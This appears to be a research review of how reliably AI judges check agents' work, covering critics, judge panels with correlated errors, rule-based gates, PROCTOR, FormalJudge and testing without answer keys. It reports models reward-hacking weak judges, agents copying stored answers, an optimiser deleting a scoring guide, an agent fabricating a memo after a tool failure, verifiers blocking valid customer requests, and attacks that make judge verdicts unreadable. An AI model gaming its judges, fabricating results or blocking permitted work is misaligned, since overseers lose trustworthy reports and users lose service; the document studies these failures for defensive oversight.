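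One programming problem asks for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. A node's subtree consists of the node and everything below it. The sum is smallest when all the other nodes hang directly from the root. The root's subtree then has size n and the other n − 1 subtrees have size 1, so the sum is 2n − 1. A program should therefore report that no tree exists if s is below 2n − 1, but the proposer's program did so only if s was below n.

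Without a critic, the Qwen3.5-35B judge traced the examples in the problem statement and one trivial case, filled in a table of ticks and passed the program. With a critic, it read that the true minimum sum was 2n − 1. It rederived this bound and tried n = 3 and s = 3, a case that neither debater had worked through. The smallest possible sum is 5, so no tree with a sum of 3 exists, but the program would build a tree anyway. The judge failed the program, which passed only 4 of the 10 hidden tests.

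### An objection that the judge ignored

In another problem, a program had to calculate how many points on a grid to block for a given n. The proposer's program started with m = 1, doubled m while m was less than n, and printed 4m. For n = 0 it printed 4, but the correct answer is 1.

The critic pointed out that the program failed at n = 0, but said it printed 0 when it printed 4. The gpt-oss-20B judge could have checked this by tracing three lines of code. Instead, it wrote in a table that the program had a special rule for n = 0 and printed 1, although the program had no such rule. The judge dismissed the objection and passed the program with a confidence of 0.99.

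### One critique or a longer exchange?

In the full debates, both sides could also reply to each other, but the replies added no measurable benefit. In the successful pairs, judges that saw only the answer and the critic's first message gave the same verdict as judges of the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. For the larger Qwen pair, one critique and a verdict cost about 2 cents per task, compared with 6 cents for the full debate. Having a second model answer the task and defend its own answer did not help as a critic did. It made no clear difference with one Qwen judge and lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points with the other.

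The gain also depends on how well the judge does without the critic. The original prompt told judges to distrust the proposer's defence and build their own counterexamples. In one case, both debaters correctly said that a program worked, but the judge invented a bug that the preceding line of code ruled out. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points, because the judge's score without the critic improved. When Qwen3.5-122B replaced Qwen3.5-35B as the judge, the gain was 3.3 points with the original prompt and 1.9 with the simpler one, which could be chance. Macro-F1 with the critic was about 0.83 to 0.85 in all four combinations of judge and prompt.

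A developer who can afford the stronger model as a critic could therefore also use it as the judge. Qwen3.5-122B scored about 0.80 when it judged from the answer alone, most of the way to the 0.85 the smaller judge reached with Qwen3.5-122B as its critic. A critic makes more sense when the judge has to be a weaker model or a person, for example because nobody trusts the stronger model.

All these tasks had a known answer and a single submission to check. Elasky and colleagues haven't tested whether a critic helps with open-ended work or long agent trajectories. An incident report may not give a critic anything as easy to test as n = 3 and s = 3. Strong models' remaining errors often lie in an early assumption, which a critic that is a copy of the agent may share.

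### Critics during training

Debate may be more useful when a model trains on the judge's verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. When they also trained the same model as a critic, which received more reward when the judge rejected the solution, the judge stayed accurate for much longer.

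Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the answer key. With the critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more useful because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training. When the judge was even weaker, the model began exploiting it sooner, but in this setting letting the model reply to the critic made up for that.

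The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs its critiques grew longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long text. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, which left less room for a careful objection.

People may benefit more from debate than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for a true and a false statement about little-known technologies. Human judges picked the true statement 41% of the time before reading a debate and 58% afterwards. Reading a one-sided argument did not improve their accuracy. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. The human judges had far more room to improve, because Carro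 and colleagues had arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic.

### Why independent judges would be so valuable

Asking more judges looks like a simpler solution. Suppose the shop accepts a report only if k judges all pass it. Each judge passes right reports with probability r and wrong ones with probability w. If the judges' errors are independent, all k pass a right report with probability rᵏ and a wrong one with probability wᵏ. Bayes' rule then gives

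odds that the report is right = odds before × (r/w)ᵏ.

Each additional judge multiplies the odds that an accepted report is correct by the same factor, so the chance that it is wrong shrinks quickly. Five judges that each pass every correct report and 37% of wrong ones would raise those odds by a factor of about 144.

Judges aren't independent if some mistakes fool all of them. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* works out what happens then by giving each wrong answer its own probability w of getting past a judge. If right answers always pass, the formula becomes

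odds that the answer is right = odds before / average of wᵏ,

where the average runs over all the wrong answers. The easily detected ones drop out after a judge or two. Those that remain are the ones most likely to fool the next judge as well, so each additional judge adds less than the one before.

Take an invented case with 1,000 answers, of which 600 are right and always pass. Of the 400 wrong ones, 40 contain a mistake that no judge notices, and each of the other 360 has a 30% chance of passing any given judge. One judge then passes 40 + 0.3 × 360 = 148 wrong answers, or 37% of them. Three judges together pass 40 + 0.3³ × 360, which is about 50. The last column shows what someone would predict from the 37% figure by assuming independent errors:

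| Judges that must all pass | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right | Prediction from independence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 148 | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| 3 | 50 | 92.3% | 96.7% |
| 5 | 41 | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 40 | 93.7% | 99.997% |

No matter how many judges the shop adds, they will all accept the 40 undetectable wrong answers, so at most 600/640, or 93.75%, of accepted answers can be right. With five judges, the independence formula predicts that 3 wrong answers will be accepted, but the actual number is 41. In general, if a share b of wrong answers fools every judge, requiring unanimous approval can multiply the odds that an accepted answer is right by at most 1/b, which is 10 in this example.

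### How extra judges can make things worse

Real judges also fail some right answers, so when every judge must pass an answer, adding judges can lower the share of accepted answers that are right. In the paper's example, half of all answers are right, and judges on average pass 67% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right rises to 79% with five judges, then falls to 62% with twenty. It falls because few right answers are clear enough to pass all twenty judges, while a larger share of the wrong ones are almost undetectable. Even with five judges, where the share peaks, only about 18% of right answers are accepted.

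The shop could check for shared errors by running its judge twice on reports it knows to be wrong. In the invented case, 18.1% of wrong answers would pass both times, compared with 13.7% if the errors were independent. That difference corresponds to a correlation of only 0.19, but it is enough to cause the limit in the table. Finding the limit takes many more verdicts per report. With five verdicts each, mistakes that always pass look almost the same as mistakes that pass 97% of the time, but adding enough judges would eventually catch only the second kind.

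The paper tests its estimates only on simulated data. Its model treats all judges as alike, so it best fits repeated calls to one judge. The model is consistent with the finding that extra votes from GPT-4o barely helped against invented claims of progress. Judges from different companies might share fewer mistakes.

### Nine judges and two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how many mistakes model judges share, using a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct.

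For each judge, Kohli recorded which pairs it got wrong, then calculated how strongly these errors were correlated between every two judges. The average correlation, φ, was 0.391. The number of effective votes follows from how much an average varies. If single votes have a variance of 1, the average of n independent votes has a variance of 1/n, while the average of k correlated votes has a variance of (1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. The two are equal when

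n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

For nine judges, n = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18, so by this measure the panel was equivalent to about two independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise n above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. A simulation of nine judges with the same individual error patterns but independent mistakes reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Unanimity was still informative, because the panel was wrong on 37% of the pairs where at least one judge disagreed.

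Different prompts and a higher sampling temperature barely changed the result, and asking the judges to reason first lowered the effective votes to 1.94. On RewardBench's answer pairs, the panel had 1.99 effective votes and was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for its best member. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. However, a developer needs labelled cases to identify the best judge, and without them a panel avoids relying on a single bad judge.

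The sentence task probably exaggerates the problem because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree. A shared "error" on one of those pairs may be a defensible reading that most annotators didn't choose. But the panel had only 2.67 effective votes even on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth four to six effective votes. None of these tests involved an agent's work, and most of the models date from 2025.

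### Random errors and shared errors

Gupta and Joshi (2026) cite Kohli's result in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of mistakes by the automatic checkers used in training. They conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. In one study, when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed at random, a model's accuracy still rose from 5% to 72%, close to the 76% it reached with correct rewards. In another, a checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python". The model learned to use the word, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker.

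This makes panels of judges less promising for training. Voting mainly removes errors that differ between judges, which often do little harm in training anyway, and leaves shared errors, which a model can learn to exploit. The review also found that judges tend to err towards accepting answers, although one reward model rejected 39% of right answers and accepted only 2% of wrong ones. One voting method that accounts for correlated errors did better than a simple majority on most benchmarks, but nobody had tested it in training.

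### What mixing model families achieves

The hope that different models would correct each other goes back at least to *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), which combined three small models from Cohere, Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Kohli, such panels beat single large judges on six datasets. This is consistent with Kohli's own finding, because a panel can beat a typical judge and still do no better than its best member.

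In Kohli's data, using judges from different model families barely reduced the shared errors. The average correlation was 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families, though only two pairs came from the same family. The three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the number of effective votes to 1.93.

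*SynthAVE* (2026), which used judges to check product labels for online shops, found a larger benefit. The correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them, perhaps because some judges differed only in their prompts. The 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel was more accurate than any single member. Adding a second model family therefore seems more useful than adding a second prompt, even if the number of effective votes stays far below the number of judges.

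Mixing model families can also offset favouritism. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) compared panels with a reference panel balanced across families and found that judges from all four families it tested favoured their own family's answers. Mixed panels may also discuss cases better. When Carro and colleagues let identical model judges deliberate, outnumbered judges gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. In mixed panels the pattern reversed, but no form of panel significantly improved the model judges' accuracy.

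Even a different kind of model may make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary judges with decision models, which write no text. The ordinary judges also made nearly all the confident errors that one decision model, Jev, made.

### Giving the judges different evidence

Giving judges better evidence can help more than adding another judge that reads the same text. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) tested three small judges from different model families on short factual claims, some of which contained an altered number or name. Without reference material, the judges unanimously accepted 15.9% of the claims with altered numbers, about three times the rate expected if their errors were independent. The rate for altered names was lower, at 3.1%, but that was 18 times the expected rate. Both rates cover only altered claims that GPT-4o could recognise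 as false, so the errors were possible to detect.

When the same three judges also read a trusted passage about each claim, they never unanimously accepted an altered claim. This was an easy test, because the passage directly contradicted the alteration. But the result was similar for 190 false scientific claims, where the judges read a published abstract. They unanimously accepted 10 of these claims without the abstracts and none with them. Larger models did not make up for missing evidence. Without the abstracts, a panel of models with 27 to 72 billion parameters unanimously accepted 21 of the 190 claims.

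Finding the right evidence is harder in practice. When a simple search program chose the passages and the judges rechecked the claims they had accepted, false passes on the scientific claims fell from 21% to about 2%, but the share of true claims they accepted also fell, from 60% to about 30%.

Evidence also didn't help the panel reject claims that contradicted themselves. It accepted about 1% of these without a reference and 14% with one. The reference seems to have made the panel more lenient in general, since it also accepted every true claim, up from 55%. The shop could have the same problem if it gave its judges the payment records to check an incident report. The records would expose a false refund total, but they might not help the judges notice a contradiction in the report's explanation of the fault.

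## What rules keep a wrong verdict from clearing bad work?

Critics and extra judges don't correct every wrong verdict, so developers also have to limit the damage a wrong verdict can do. Researchers have proposed several rules for this, but most of the evidence for them is indirect because few experiments have compared the same agents with and without a rule.

### Fixed checks first

One rule is to run deterministic checks before calling the judge, and never to let the judge overturn a failed check. *Bounded Loops* proved that requiring work to pass both the checks and the judge can't raise the false-pass rate above that of the checks alone. Under this rule, no judge at the online shop could approve a code change whose tests fail.

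Running the checks first also saves money. Wahi estimates that a fixed check on a proposed change costs almost nothing, a review by a model uses about ten thousand tokens, and rerunning a test suite uses tens of millions.

A fixed check can't catch a fault that nobody wrote a rule for. A badly designed check also makes mistakes that the judge has no power to correct. In Wahi's compliance suites, code compared the passage that an agent flagged with the passage that a human reviewer had flagged. It calculated

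J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of words the two passages share divided by the number of words in either, and failed anything below 0.5. Suppose the reviewer marked a provision of 60 different words and the agent quoted only the 25 that matter. The overlap is 25/60, or 0.42, so the check fails an answer that a person would accept. Wahi saw correct answers fail in this way.

A veto makes sense for conditions that all good work must meet, such as a refund total that matches the duplicate charges. If good work usually but not always passes a check, a failure should send the case to a person instead.

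### Evidence from the record

A second rule requires the judge to cite recorded evidence, such as a tool result, rather than the agent's own account. It is meant for cases like the Beppu booking, where the judge believed the agent's claim about the check-in date over the record of what the agent clicked.

Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, tested judges that work this way. They had seven models judge each of 2,203 cases from four benchmarks with the full record and again with part of it missing. They removed evidence by merging several operations into one summary step, by showing only the result of a sub-agent's work, or by replacing the earlier history with a marker. The agent's actions and the correct verdict stayed the same. Some judges gave a verdict directly, while others first had to identify the evidence for it and decide whether that evidence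 was sufficient.

Merging operations or hiding a sub-agent's work made the judges lose 31% of the verdicts they had got right with the full record. Removing the earlier history made them lose 20%. Direct judges more often gave a wrong verdict, while judges that had to cite evidence tended to give no verdict. Restoring the missing record recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts but lost 5.2% of those that had survived.

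Requiring judges to cite evidence didn't reliably improve their verdicts when the record was complete. On a benchmark of individual agent steps, it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's balanced accuracy by 12.5 points but lowered gpt-oss-20B's by 9.9. The rule seems most useful for getting judges to give no verdict where they would otherwise give a wrong one.

A judge can also cite evidence and still misjudge it. *EVIDENT* (2026), a test of agents that operate graphical interfaces, uses a judge that describes the evidence in words and then rules on that description. The judge agreed with people on about 90% of runs, but its errors show two weaknesses of the approach. In one case, the description left out the visual details of a photograph, so the later steps could not check the agent's answer. In another, the judge rejected a correct answer because the agent had not opened a city's alerts page, although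 the human annotator accepted the evidence the agent had found elsewhere.

### An "unresolved" verdict

A third rule is to let the judge answer "unresolved" when the record is incomplete, and to send those cases to a person. A judge that had to choose between pass and fail would have to guess.

Telling a judge not to guess is not enough to prevent wrong verdicts. Mohammadi showed one judge only the request and the reply, and told it in the prompt that unseen steps were not evidence of a fault. The judge still flagged 33% of the clean runs. It could report low confidence but could not withhold a verdict.

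An accuracy figure can make a judge that withholds verdicts look worse than it is. Sheshanarayana and Goli count a withheld verdict as a lost one. On the benchmark of agent steps, merging operations made Gemini 3.7 Flash lose 18% of its correct verdicts when it judged directly and 33% when it had to cite evidence. Requiring evidence could still make it safer for deciding whether work passes, because a withheld verdict goes to a person and a wrong one may clear bad work. You et al. recommend reporting both the share of cases a judge decides and its accuracy on those cases.

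Letting the judge leave reports unresolved takes up people's time. If the shop's judge did this with 30% of 1,000 reports, engineers would have 300 to read. The option also works only when the judge detects that something is wrong, and Claude never used a similar option in Shah and colleagues' test with outdated internet standards. Before relying on it, the shop should test the judge on old reports to see whether it leaves unresolved most of the cases it would otherwise get wrong.

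### No verdict, no pass

A cautious system never treats a failed call to the judge or an unreadable verdict as a pass, but some widely available software does. LiteLLM is a gateway that routes requests to models from different providers, and its documentation, *LLM-as-a-Judge*, describes a feature in which a judge scores each response from 0 to 100. LiteLLM can block responses that score below a threshold, but if the call to the judge fails or the verdict is unreadable, LiteLLM logs a warning and delivers the response anyway.

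LiteLLM makes the judge call without retries or a backup model, so that no other model replaces the chosen judge. If that judge went down, every response would get through. An attacker could also get a response through by writing it so that the judge produces an unreadable verdict. Letting these responses through may be acceptable for a chat service that uses the judge to check politeness, since the alternative is to stop answering customers, but it would be a poor choice for approving refunds.

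Recording a missing verdict as a fail can cause good work to be rejected. In one of Wahi's loops, a revised prompt changed the format of the agent's output from a single object to a list. The agent's classifications were correct, but the scoring script crashed on the new format. Depending on the set-up, the crash either halted the loop or produced a pass rate of 0%, so the software threw out a good revision.

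It is better to record a missing verdict as neither a pass nor a fail, retry the call, and then send the case to a person. These steps don't help when a verdict is readable but wrong.

### A judge as capable as the agent

Weaker judges miss more of a strong agent's errors, so another rule is to use a judge at least as capable as the agent. Im's data partly supports this rule. People rejected the agent's decision about changing the database in 53 episodes. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model than the agents, caught 34 of these without seeing the airline's policy, far more than the small judge did.

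With the policy, Sol caught 51 of the 53, but it also marked as failed most of the episodes that people considered fully correct. A developer who switches to a more capable judge therefore has to measure again how often it fails correct work.

The rule helps little with the most capable agents, because the only judges available at that level are copies of the same model, which may repeat its mistakes, and rival models, which may share some of them. A judge's capability is also a poor guide to how well it resists manipulation.

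### Separating who proposes, judges and acts

The remaining rule divides power, so that no model can propose a change, approve it and put it into effect. Wahi's PROCTOR, a system for improving an agent's instructions, is the fullest example. Wahi built it after failures such as agents copying stored answers and an optimiser deleting a scoring guide. It has four roles:

- The Orchestrator runs the tests, edits the files and applies changes. It is the only role with tools, and the only one that keeps records from one round to the next.
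- The Critic reads the failed cases and explains what went wrong. It may not write new instructions.
- The Optimizer drafts a change, called a patch, from the Critic's explanation. It can't test or apply the patch.
- The Teacher is a judge that reads the patch. It assesses whether the patch would help on other cases, keeps the instructions well structured and concise, and asks for things the agent can do.

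PROCTOR removes tools from the last three roles instead of telling them not to use any. Wahi had found such instructions unreliable. In one suite, four cases timed out because the agent kept trying to open a file it had no tools to open. Adding an instruction not to try fixed only two of them, because an earlier line still required the file. The other two worked after Wahi moved the new instruction above that line and stated that it took priority.

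Giving PROCTOR's models separate roles doesn't make their judgements independent. The models all belong to one family and may share the same blind spots. The Teacher also reads text that another model wrote to win its approval.

### PROCTOR's acceptance rule

The Orchestrator applies a patch only if

M(p) ∧ T(p) = 1,

and keeps it only if

R(S ⊕ p) ≥ R(S).

Here S is the current set of instructions, p is the patch, and S ⊕ p is the patched set. M(p) is 1 if the patch passes every fixed check, T(p) is 1 if the Teacher approves it, and ∧ means "and". R is the agent's pass rate on the training cases, which the Critic and the Optimizer are allowed to access. The Orchestrator rejects any patch that fails a fixed check, even if the Teacher approves it. It also restores the old instructions if the pass rate falls after it applies a patch that passed the checks and that the Teacher approved.

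There are four fixed checks. They reject a patch that

- adds more than one example;
- makes more than two edits, or more than five if the Critic has asked for a restructuring;
- tells the agent to read files, browse, run commands or call other services;
- leaves instructions that the software can't read, or changes the agreed output format.

The Optimizer learns the reason for a rejection and gets up to three attempts.

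The second condition depends on judges more than its notation shows. For free-form contract work, a judge determines R by deciding whether each case passes. The earlier patch, which filled every explanation with terms the judge favours, would have met the second condition easily. Unless the patch failed one of the fixed checks, only the Teacher, which is another judge, could have stopped it.

### Held-out cases and impossible cases

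Before the first round, the Orchestrator sets aside some of the cases, with the same proportion of passes and fails as the full set. The other roles never see them, and the Orchestrator reads only their overall pass rate. It raises a warning when the pass rate improves on the training cases but not on the held-out ones.

PROCTOR skips the held-out check for suites with fewer than 20 cases, which include seven of Wahi's ten suites. Most of the other suites have only four to eight held-out cases, so a single case can move the result by 12 to 25 points. Even a large held-out set can't reveal instructions fitted to the judge, because the same judge scores the held-out cases.

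Each suite also contains a planted case, which Wahi calls a canary, that no honest run can pass, like the full-stop case that had exposed the copied answers. A perfect score therefore triggers a search for leaked answers. This check doesn't require knowing how an agent got the answers, but it would miss an agent that copied them selectively and failed the planted case.

### Thirteen rejections and reversions

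Wahi counts 13 occasions on which PROCTOR's automatic rules stopped or reversed a change, in about fifty iterations:

| Reason | Number |
| --- | --- |
| The pass rate fell after the patch | 6 |
| The patch told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The patch added too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder replaced the scoring guide | 1 |
| An agent passed the impossible case | 1 |

The six reversions are the clearest successes. All six patches had passed the fixed checks and received the Teacher's approval, yet one cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The Teacher's approval is therefore weak evidence that a patch will work.

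Some of the other entries are less convincing. One is the placeholder prompt, which Wahi says elsewhere in the paper was caught only by a human audit. Both rejections for too many examples came from a mismatch between two rule files. The guidance given to PROCTOR's models allowed three examples per patch, while the fixed check allowed one, so the Optimizer broke a limit it hadn't been given.

Wahi also didn't run the same loops without the rules, and leaves the comparison with another optimiser to a companion paper. The 13 cases show that the rules sometimes fire, though none did on the largest suite. Wahi doesn't report how many bad patches got past every rule, so the share of bad changes the rules stop is unknown.

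Wahi lists several failures that PROCTOR doesn't solve. Judges can still be too lenient, and Wahi has not measured how far the proposed limits on their scores would help. PROCTOR also has no fixed rule that addresses two other errors. In one case, the judge misjudged which problem mattered. A contract clause contained a stray semicolon and an illegal three-year term with automatic renewal. The agent reported the illegal term, but the judge failed the agent for not reporting the semicolon. In the other case, the agent and a human reviewer agreed that a clause was invalid but gave different, equally sound reasons, and the judge failed the agent because its explanation lacked an expected phrase.

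Retries add another risk. The Optimizer retains the Teacher's objections from one attempt to the next, so a patch that succeeds on the third attempt may have improved only at passing the Teacher's review.

### Six rounds of revising a judge

Wahi also tried to improve a judge directly. The judge rated the quality of 54 codebases from 1 to 5, and Wahi revised its prompt over six rounds. The table shows how many of its ratings exactly matched the reference labels and how far off they were on average:

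| Round | Change | Exact matches | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Original scoring guide | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks in server code | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for unclosed subscriptions in interface code | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Rationale before the score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

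Rewriting the guide in rounds 2 to 5 brought no clear progress. In round 6, Wahi kept the guide's wording and required the judge to write its rationale before its score. Exact agreement rose from 42.6% to 51.9%. According to Wahi, a judge that gives its score first writes the rationale to justify that score. A rule about the order of the output is also harder to ignore than advice about what to value.

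The gain is only five codebases, or three compared with the original prompt, and each figure comes from a single run. Senior engineers rated only 15 of the codebases, and a model that Wahi had calibrated against their ratings labeled the other 39. The last round may therefore have brought the judge closer to that model rather than to the engineers. Reasoning first adds so little overhead that it is worth adopting anyway, but this experiment doesn't establish how much it helps.

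Accuracy on the few tuning cases was also misleadingly high. The same prompt matched 80% of the labels on the 15 codebases that Wahi had used for tuning. If these were the 15 that the engineers had rated, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

### Turning requirements into logic

Another approach leaves less for the judge to decide. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that breaks a request into small facts and logical conditions. A solver, a program that checks whether logical statements hold, then works out the verdict.

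Suppose a user asks an agent to book a trip to Paris for at most $800 and adds that, if it books a flight, the hotel stay must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay from 15 March. FormalJudge processes this in four steps:

1. A language model splits the request into facts to look up and conditions to check.
2. Ordinary code reads facts such as prices and dates from the tool results where it can. A model answers the remaining questions, mostly with yes or no.
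3. A model writes the conditions in Dafny, a programming language that supports logical proofs. The budget condition becomes 750 ≤ 800, and the date condition becomes "if there is a flight, check-in ≥ arrival".
4. The solver evaluates the conditions. The budget condition holds but the date condition doesn't, so the run fails.

The solver makes no arithmetic or logical mistakes here, but it checks only the formula, and the published date condition is looser than the user's request. A hotel stay from 17 March would satisfy the condition, even though the traveller would have nowhere to sleep on the first night. A model still selects the conditions, writes them and answers the yes-or-no questions. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues report that most of the remaining errors come from splitting up the request and extracting the facts.

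They tested the system on runs by seven agents, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the model inside every method. These are the average accuracies:

| Test | Plain judge | Judge that writes Python checks | FormalJudge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent-SafetyBench (unsafe actions) | 60% | 66% | 76% |
| VitaBench (users' requirements) | 66% | 70% | 75% |
| Deceivers (invented results) | 65% | 75% | 94% |

Frontier models, including Opus 4.5 itself, produced many of the reference labels for the first two tests, so the figures partly measure agreement with other judges.

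On Deceivers, the labels follow from the design of the test, but the comparison favours FormalJudge for another reason. The researchers broke the agents' tools in half of the runs. Such a run counts as deceptive if the agent gives a full answer without disclosing the problem. One of FormalJudge's formulas states almost the same condition:

tool error ∧ substantive answer ∧ ¬problem disclosed,

where ¬ means "not". The plain judge had to decide whether the agent was "honest" or "deceptive" without this definition. In one run, the agent failed to open a PDF about media ethics and wrote a confident memo on its contents anyway. The plain judge called the run honest, while FormalJudge caught it.

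The formula could also produce false alarms. The answer to the question about tool errors is "yes" if any error occurred, so an agent that retries successfully but doesn't mention the first failure could count as deceptive.

FormalJudge also did well with weak models. Using Qwen2.5-7B, it was more than 90% accurate on Deceivers runs by the larger Qwen2.5-72B, while ordinary judges were 62% to 71% accurate on that agent's runs. This fits the finding that a weak judge can do well when each check is simple. But someone had already worked out what to check, and the shop would have to do that itself before the method could help with a new kind of incident.

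### Judges that gather their own evidence

A judge can also look for evidence instead of relying on what its user supplies. The survey by You and colleagues calls this Agent-as-a-Judge. Instead of going straight from the work and its context to a verdict, such a judge repeats a loop:

sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ), and at the end ŷ = g(s_T).

At step t, the judge runs a check aₜ, such as a database query, and gets a result oₜ. The function u adds the result to the judge's findings so far, sₜ, and g turns the final findings into a verdict. At the shop, such a judge could check with the bank whether a refund had gone through, and find a reversal that the agent's trajectory doesn't show.

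The survey found that evidence-gathering judges had no consistent advantage over ordinary judges on benchmarks where the judge picks the better of two answers. The best evidence-gathering judge outscored the best ordinary one on RM-Bench, 83.7% to 73.9%, but scored slightly lower on JudgeBench, 66.7% to 67.7%. These benchmarks provide little evidence about how well judges look up the state of a system, because the judge already has both answers.

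*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more relevant test on 516 agent trajectories from web search, file and database work, and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, the researchers restored the system to the state in which the agent had left it and let the judge inspect it. For the search tasks, the judge could search for information itself. Access to tools raised the average F1 score by 0.13, to 0.72, a clear improvement that still leaves many wrong verdicts. For budget reasons, the researchers tested only two models as evidence-gathering judges, GPT-5-mini at a low reasoning setting and DeepSeek-V3.2.

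The model still decides what to look up, whether it has found enough and what the results mean. You et al. warn that it may investigate the wrong claim, find weak evidence or misread a tool's output, and still produce a verdict that looks well supported. For example, a judge could confirm all 212 refunds in the payment database without checking whether the shop had charged other customers twice.

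Tools also let a judge do damage, for example if it follows instructions planted in a document it reads. The shop should therefore let its judge read the payment records but not change them.

### Gates that rejected valid requests

Im tested several safeguards together on the airline and retail tasks. Before an agent changed the database, a verifier running on GPT-4.1 mini checked the proposed change against the evidence. Im compared four set-ups, each with 540 episodes:

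- no gate;
- a gate that recorded the verifier's objection but let the change go ahead;
- a gate that also sent the objection to the agent, which could revise its draft up to twice before the last draft went ahead;
- a gate that blocked a draft if it still failed after the revisions, and ended the episode with a handover to a person.

The gates did not significantly reduce forbidden writes. Im compared matched pairs of episodes, one without a gate and one with the full gate. In 21 pairs, only the episode without a gate had a forbidden write, and in 15 pairs, only the one with the gate did. The most promising result was for GPT-4.1 mini on airline tasks, where the counts were 11 and 4, but that difference could be due to chance.

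On retail tasks, where agents rarely made forbidden writes, the gate may have done harm. Im used the write check, which tests whether the agent made a change when, and only when, the task called for one. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, 17 episodes passed this check without a gate and failed it with the full gate, while 4 did the reverse. This difference was also not significant after Im corrected for the number of tests.

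The records of two retail episodes suggest that the verifier objected to valid actions because it had not seen the evidence supporting them. It read a summary containing the last 20 messages, each cut to 800 characters. If the summary was still longer than 6,000 characters, the software kept only the last eight messages. In one episode, a customer wanted to change a pending order, which the policy allowed. The tool's reply gave the order's status at character 950, so the verifier never saw it. The verifier rejected the change five times, mostly because the conversation did not confirm the status, and the gate ended the episode. In the other episode, the summary left out the messages in which the customer had proved their identity. The verifier objected that nobody had checked the customer's identity, and the agent gave up on a valid cancellation and return.

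In both cases, the verifier was right that its summary lacked the evidence. An "unresolved" verdict that sent the software back to the full record would probably have helped. The same cut-off affected more messages in retail tasks, where 59% of tool results were longer than 800 characters, compared with 28% in airline tasks.

Im did not repair the summary and repeat the experiment, so it is unclear how much of the result the flawed summary explains. A complete record might have prevented the wrongful rejections without stopping many more forbidden writes, because GPT-4.1 mini had passed nearly all of those writes as a judge even when it read the full text.

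## How can a judge be tested where there is no answer key?

The online shop wants a judge for its incident reports because no code can check a diagnosis. To learn how often that judge is wrong, the shop needs reports whose diagnosis somebody already knows to be right or wrong. More generally, developers cannot measure a judge's accuracy in the cases where judges are most useful, because nobody knows the right answer.

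Developers therefore test the judge on a substitute and assume that the result carries over:

| Substitute | What the shop would do | What it has to assume |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert labels | Have engineers investigate a sample of real reports | The engineers are right and apply the same standard |
| Planted faults | Change the stated cause in reports it knows to be right | The agent's own mistakes are about as easy to spot as the planted ones |
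| Similar tasks with checkable answers | Break a test copy of its software on purpose, so that it knows the cause | The judge makes errors at the same rate on staged and real incidents |

### What each substitute can miss

Expert labels come closest to what the shop wants to know, but they take a lot of work to collect, especially if the agent is good and wrong reports are rare. Measuring a false-pass rate of about 25% to within 10 percentage points takes about 72 wrong reports. If only 5% of the agent's reports are wrong, engineers would have to investigate about 1,440 to find that many. They also have to check reports that the judge passed, because false passes occur only among those.

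Planting faults takes much less human work. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) describes nine ways to damage a correct agent trajectory, such as changing a value passed to a tool, inserting a call to a tool that doesn't exist, or cutting the run off halfway. The judge sees the original and the damaged copy, in both orders, and should prefer the original. The method assumes the damage always makes the run worse, but a run can be just as good without a step it didn't need. KC also acknowledges that the method doesn't cover subtle faults, such as small factual errors in fluent text.

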